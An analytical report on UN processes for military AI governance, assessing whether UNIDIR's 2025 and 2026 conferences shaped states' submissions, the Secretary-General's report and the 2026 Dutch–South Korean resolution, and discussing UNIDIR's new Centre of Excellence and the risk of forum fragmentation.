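Timing was also a problem for supporters of a working group. The First Committee would vote in October 2026, before a November conference at which states would decide the future of the autonomous weapons talks. A new process created in October might duplicate those talks or draw attention away from them, but waiting could mean losing a year. Small delegations had another reason to hesitate, because they had recently had to keep up with UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

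The third Dutch and South Korean resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The First Committee adopted it on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, five more than the year before.

A structured dialogue is not a standard UN format. The name suggests something more regular than a single three-day meeting and less formal than a working group, but it doesn't establish how long the dialogue will run, whether it can issue recommendations or whether one state can block them. Those details will determine whether the Assembly has taken the step Guterres asked for in 2025 or has mainly arranged more discussion.

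The autonomous weapons talks have made more progress on substance but are also stuck on whether to adopt binding rules. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding.

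The two sets of talks will therefore overlap for at least two more years. Austria, which led an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, had been waiting for the November outcome before deciding whether to seek a separate process in the Assembly. If it seeks one, the Assembly could have one process for autonomous weapons and another for all other military AI, and many of the same diplomats would have to staff both.

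The full Assembly may already have voted on the 2026 resolution, but no record of the result has been found. By 4 December it had adopted a Chinese text on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). The military AI resolution received 171 votes in committee, so its adoption is close to certain. A later vote would not be unusual, since the Assembly did not adopt the 2024 resolution until 24 December.

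## How has the conference fed into states' consultations?

Both editions of the conference took place within two weeks of a milestone in the UN consultations on military AI, and some of the diplomats who represent their governments in the UN talks also spoke at the 2026 conference. States could therefore easily have used what they heard there, but it is much harder to show that any did. UN documents contain traces of UNIDIR's work, and those whose source can be identified come from its research and formal advice rather than the conference.

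### The calendar

The 2025 conference closed on 28 March, two weeks before the 11 April deadline for submitting views under resolution 79/239. UNIDIR notes this timing and describes the conference as a channel for "substantive input" to governance initiatives, but it does not name a government that used anything from the conference.

The conference came early enough to influence many of the replies in the UN Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Of the first 24 in alphabetical order, from Argentina to South Korea, 23 are dated after the conference, including 14 dated on the day of the deadline. The other, Iran's, is dated 12 March. But the dates don't show when officials settled the contents of the replies. In the two weeks between the conference and the deadline, a government could have added a paragraph, but probably couldn't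 have got a new position approved by its foreign and defence ministries.

The timing in 2025 may also have been luck. The Office for Disarmament Affairs asked for views only on 12 February, when UNIDIR had presumably already set the date of its international conference, then six weeks away.

In 2026 UNIDIR clearly planned it. UNIDIR held the conference "consecutively" to the informal exchanges, which ended on 17 June, and opened it the next morning. Delegates could simply stay on in Geneva, but nothing they heard could affect a meeting that was already over. (UNIDIR's preparatory webinars and policy notes are better candidates, because delegates could have used those in time.)

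The second conference took place early enough to inform the First Committee's work that autumn. Its first guest was Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, whose office had just run the exchanges and still had to write the summary for the committee. The committee adopted the third Dutch and South Korean resolution on 30 October, more than four months after the conference. Either the summary or the resolution could have drawn on the conference, but no sponsor appears to have credited it publicly.

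### What UNIDIR put on paper

*AI in the Military Domain: A Briefing Note for States* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) was UNIDIR's most direct attempt to help governments work out their replies to the Secretary-General in the 2025 consultation. It contains background on the technology, points for governments to consider and suggested reading. UNIDIR cites the note in its own submission to the consultation, so it was probably available before the deadline.

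That submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, made ten recommendations. Seven are for national governments and armed forces, and two are for regional organisations. The most ambitious is for the UN to set up a permanent platform where states regularly discuss military AI. UNIDIR published a version of the text as a policy road map in July 2025.

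States would first use the platform to agree on basic principles, borrowing from texts they have already accepted, such as the guiding principles from the autonomous weapons talks. They would later turn these into voluntary guidelines for state behaviour, perhaps a code of conduct with technical documents attached. They could also agree to report accidents and near misses, and to notify one another of certain exercises involving AI so that neighbours don't misread them. UNIDIR's model is the UN's programme of action on small arms, which has a separate instrument on tracing weapons. Voluntary guidelines would still leave states free to negotiate binding rules for particular uses.

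In June 2025, Guterres recommended something similar, a "dedicated and inclusive process". UNIDIR's submission, which he annexed to his report, may have influenced him. But several states had also asked for a new process, and Egypt noted in its reply that he had called for norms on military AI before the Assembly adopted its first resolution. The summary sections of his report drew only on states' submissions, so UNIDIR's advice could have affected his conclusions but not, at least directly, his account of what governments wanted.

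The conference had closed at most two weeks before the submission, but Persi Paoli and colleagues do not mention it in their introduction, recommendations or conclusion. They refer only to UNIDIR's "convening power" and to "expert dialogues" in general.

UNIDIR took longer to publish a written account of the conference itself. The "AISE Markers" reports on the 2025 edition came out in 2026, too late to be used in governments' replies, the Secretary-General's report or resolution 80/58. In Benchmark I, on governance, Afina and Mannsperger set out the participants' shared understandings, possible areas of tension and unresolved questions. In Benchmark II, on technology, they found shared understandings on the movement of technology between civilian and military use, the management of systems over their whole life, data, and assurance, meaning the evidence that a system works as intended. A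 third report covers practical uses.

These reports show where experts agreed, which is weaker than agreement among governments. The organisers had also chosen data practices and whole-life management as themes in advance, so participants could be expected to discuss them at length. UNIDIR said the series was meant to give the 2026 conference a starting point, and it did not present the reports as advice for the UN talks.

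### Traces in the Secretary-General's report

The summary of states' views contains one sentence about UNIDIR, which says that states had taken part in activities that UNIDIR and the Office for Disarmament Affairs organised. The summary does not name the conference, although the same chapter lists more than a dozen other meetings and initiatives. One of these, an informal meeting of Security Council members on AI, took place on 4 April 2025, a week after the conference, so the conference was not too recent to include. A more likely explanation is that governments list the meetings they organised or where they endorsed a text.

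None of the first 23 governments in the report, from Argentina to Peru, mentioned the conference in its reply. Only Germany named UNIDIR, saying that it helps fund the institute's research and belongs to its expert network on the governance of military AI. Mexico praised a UN dialogue on military AI that the Office for Disarmament Affairs, not UNIDIR, had run.

Similar vocabulary is poor evidence that the conference influenced states. Egypt and Indonesia both stressed the "human element", one of the conference's themes. But Italy used the same phrase about autonomous weapons, and Egypt and Indonesia could easily have taken it from the older talks on those weapons.

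### The diplomats on stage

Two panels of diplomats filled the last hour and forty minutes of the 2026 conference. Afina moderated the first, on governance, with Denis Zhuikov of Russia, Claudio Leopoldino of Brazil and Mahmoud ElNasharty, a legal adviser at Egypt's mission in Geneva. Persi Paoli moderated the second, on the roles of different groups, with three ambassadors who work on disarmament: Anne Lazar-Sury of France, Song Si-jin of South Korea and Shen Jian of China. The United States, which had stayed away from the informal exchanges, had no diplomat on either panel.

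UNIDIR posted a recording of the conference, but its written accounts do not include what the six diplomats said about next steps. Fourteen months earlier, three of their governments had described what they wanted in their replies to the Secretary-General. France favoured a universal process, perhaps in the First Committee, with rules that ensured consensus. Egypt wanted a "single-track" platform under the UN, and China supported a UN role and forums open to everyone. Brazil had not replied by the deadline, so the panel was a chance to hear its views, which are missing from the 2025 report.

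Song is the strongest link between the conference and a UN decision. Days after calling for follow-up steps at the informal exchanges, he appeared on stage at the conference with his French and Chinese counterparts, and South Korea later co-sponsored the October resolution. He probably learned something useful there about what the others would accept. But he had made that call before the conference opened, and disarmament ambassadors in Geneva have many other occasions to meet.

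### One proposal, followed through

The idea that every government should write a national strategy for military AI makes a good test, because UNIDIR has promoted it for years and it came up at both conferences. Only some of the links between UNIDIR's work and the UN texts are visible:

1. From research to proposal: shown. Afina published draft guidelines for national strategies in 2024, before the first conference.
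2. From the 2025 conference back into the guidelines: missing. The Dutch defence ministry explained there how it had built its own AI strategy, but UNIDIR was still calling the guidelines a draft in June 2026.
3. From UNIDIR to the UN: shown. In their submission, Persi Paoli and colleagues recommended that each government adopt a strategy, back it with action plans and review it regularly. Their reading list includes the draft guidelines.
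4. From UNIDIR to governments' replies: missing. Chile, Norway and Peru all recommended national strategies without citing UNIDIR. Norway had published its own in 2023, a year before the guidelines.
5. From UNIDIR to the Secretary-General's own words: missing. In a separate United Nations report, on science and technology, he noted that a growing number of states had adopted strategy documents. He was describing a trend, which is not the same as endorsing anyone's guidelines.
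6. From the 2026 conference to the October resolution: missing. Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry gave a five-minute talk on what other countries could learn from Kenya's experience with national strategies. Nothing public connects it to the resolution.

The only documented route to the UN (steps 1 and 3) bypasses the conference. A delegate may well have started work on a strategy at home after Hassan's talk, but that would appear in national policy, perhaps years later, and not in a resolution.

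### Would it have happened anyway?

Much of the consultation among states would have happened without the conference. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI three months before the first conference, so the conference cannot have caused it. UNIDIR (2025) wrote in the road map that the resolution built on political momentum from REAIM and the Political Declaration, and it has called the two processes "incubators for policy action".

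Ten of the first 23 government replies named REAIM, and one named UNIDIR. The General Assembly took its wording on human judgement and control almost directly from REAIM's Seoul summit, while no phrase from the conference can be traced into a UN text. National strategies may also reflect REAIM's influence more than the conference's, since REAIM's first summit invited states to write them in 2023, and both Chile and Peru had endorsed REAIM texts.

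The call for a permanent dialogue had several sources as well. UNIDIR and a number of states made it in April 2025, and Guterres did in June. The Global Commission, a product of REAIM, then also recommended a permanent and inclusive dialogue, according to HCSS. The idea for the "structured dialogue" that the Netherlands and South Korea proposed in 2026 therefore need not have come from the conference.

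The rival explanation is weaker for Russia. At UNIDIR's conference, a Russian diplomat discussed governance in public with Brazilian and Egyptian colleagues. REAIM could not have arranged this discussion because its hosts had excluded Russia. RAISE has a Russian member and could have arranged part of it, but it is a small group of experts. It is unknown whether the panel affected Russia's position.

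UNIDIR's other work is harder to separate from the conference, because the same people work on both. Afina and Persi Paoli wrote the briefing note, led the work on the submission and moderated the closing panels. They could use something they heard from a Kenyan officer or a French ambassador in their next paper without citing the conference. The lack of documented links is therefore weak evidence that the conference had no effect, but it is a good reason not to claim that it had one.

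### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on the evening of 17 June 2026, after the informal exchanges ended and the day before the conference began. The Centre is partly a reorganisation of existing work. Persi Paoli said in UNIDIR's launch interview, *A new home for AI governance* (2026), that it brings the institute's existing research, dialogue and training under one framework. UNIDIR (2026) now lists the conference, RAISE, the industry framework and an online database of AI policies under the Centre's name.

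UNIDIR's staff run the Centre, with advice from an expert council. The new work Persi Paoli described includes research on AI agents, guidance for national strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms. If UNIDIR turns the 2024 draft guidelines into that guidance and explains what it changed and why, outsiders can more easily see whether the conference contributed.

In October, Geiss announced that UNIDIR planned to launch a forum on 22 October for people from "every relevant sector", along with a project on the misuse of AI by armed groups, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). REAIM has brought governments, companies and researchers together since 2023, so ABC News was too generous in describing the forum as the first of its kind. The article also described Geiss as vague about what the initiative would do. UNIDIR describes the forum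 as a place to exchange views and build connections, open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society. RAISE does much the same for a selected group, so the main difference seems to be the forum's openness.

The industry framework is more concrete. Geiss argued that companies' design decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and predictable and can operate within the law. UNIDIR planned consultations on the framework that week with defence technology firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Some companies of these kinds had discussed their responsibilities at the June conference, so the conference could influence the framework too. That influence would reach companies first, and states only if governments wrote the voluntary guidelines into their contracts or laws.

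Geiss also said that all five major nuclear powers had provided funding: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. He seems to have meant funding for the Centre, although he may have meant UNIDIR as a whole, which all five supported in 2025. Neither ABC News nor UNIDIR's page on the Centre gives amounts. Because the United States had voted against resolution 80/58, even a small US contribution would suggest that its government objects less to discussing military AI at a UN institute than to a process run by the Assembly.

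### Another forum?

In April 2025, Egypt and Pakistan had both warned the Secretary-General about fragmentation. If states discuss the same subject in several forums, they may adopt conflicting rules, or small delegations may be unable to attend everything. Egypt wanted a single UN track, while Pakistan argued that no single forum would be enough and wanted to divide the work among existing UN bodies. Nuclear risks, for example, would go to the Conference on Disarmament.

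UNIDIR replies that the Centre will complement other initiatives and provide continuity between them. Geiss said at the launch that the problem was parallel efforts that don't connect, rather than a lack of effort. He wanted better coordination and did not think a single framework should be the goal.

The reply is convincing on the risk of conflicting rules, because the Centre can't make rules. Pakistan also seems comfortable with the Centre, since it organised a breakfast briefing with UNIDIR and Switzerland on the morning of the launch. The reply is less convincing on delegations' time. A diplomat from a small mission who covers military AI may now have to follow REAIM, the Assembly's structured dialogue, the autonomous weapons talks, UNIDIR's conference and UNIDIR's forum, usually alongside several other subjects. UNIDIR says the Centre will make it easier for developing countries to take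 part. It could do that by summarising the other meetings for them, but if it mainly adds meetings of its own, it will take up more of their time.
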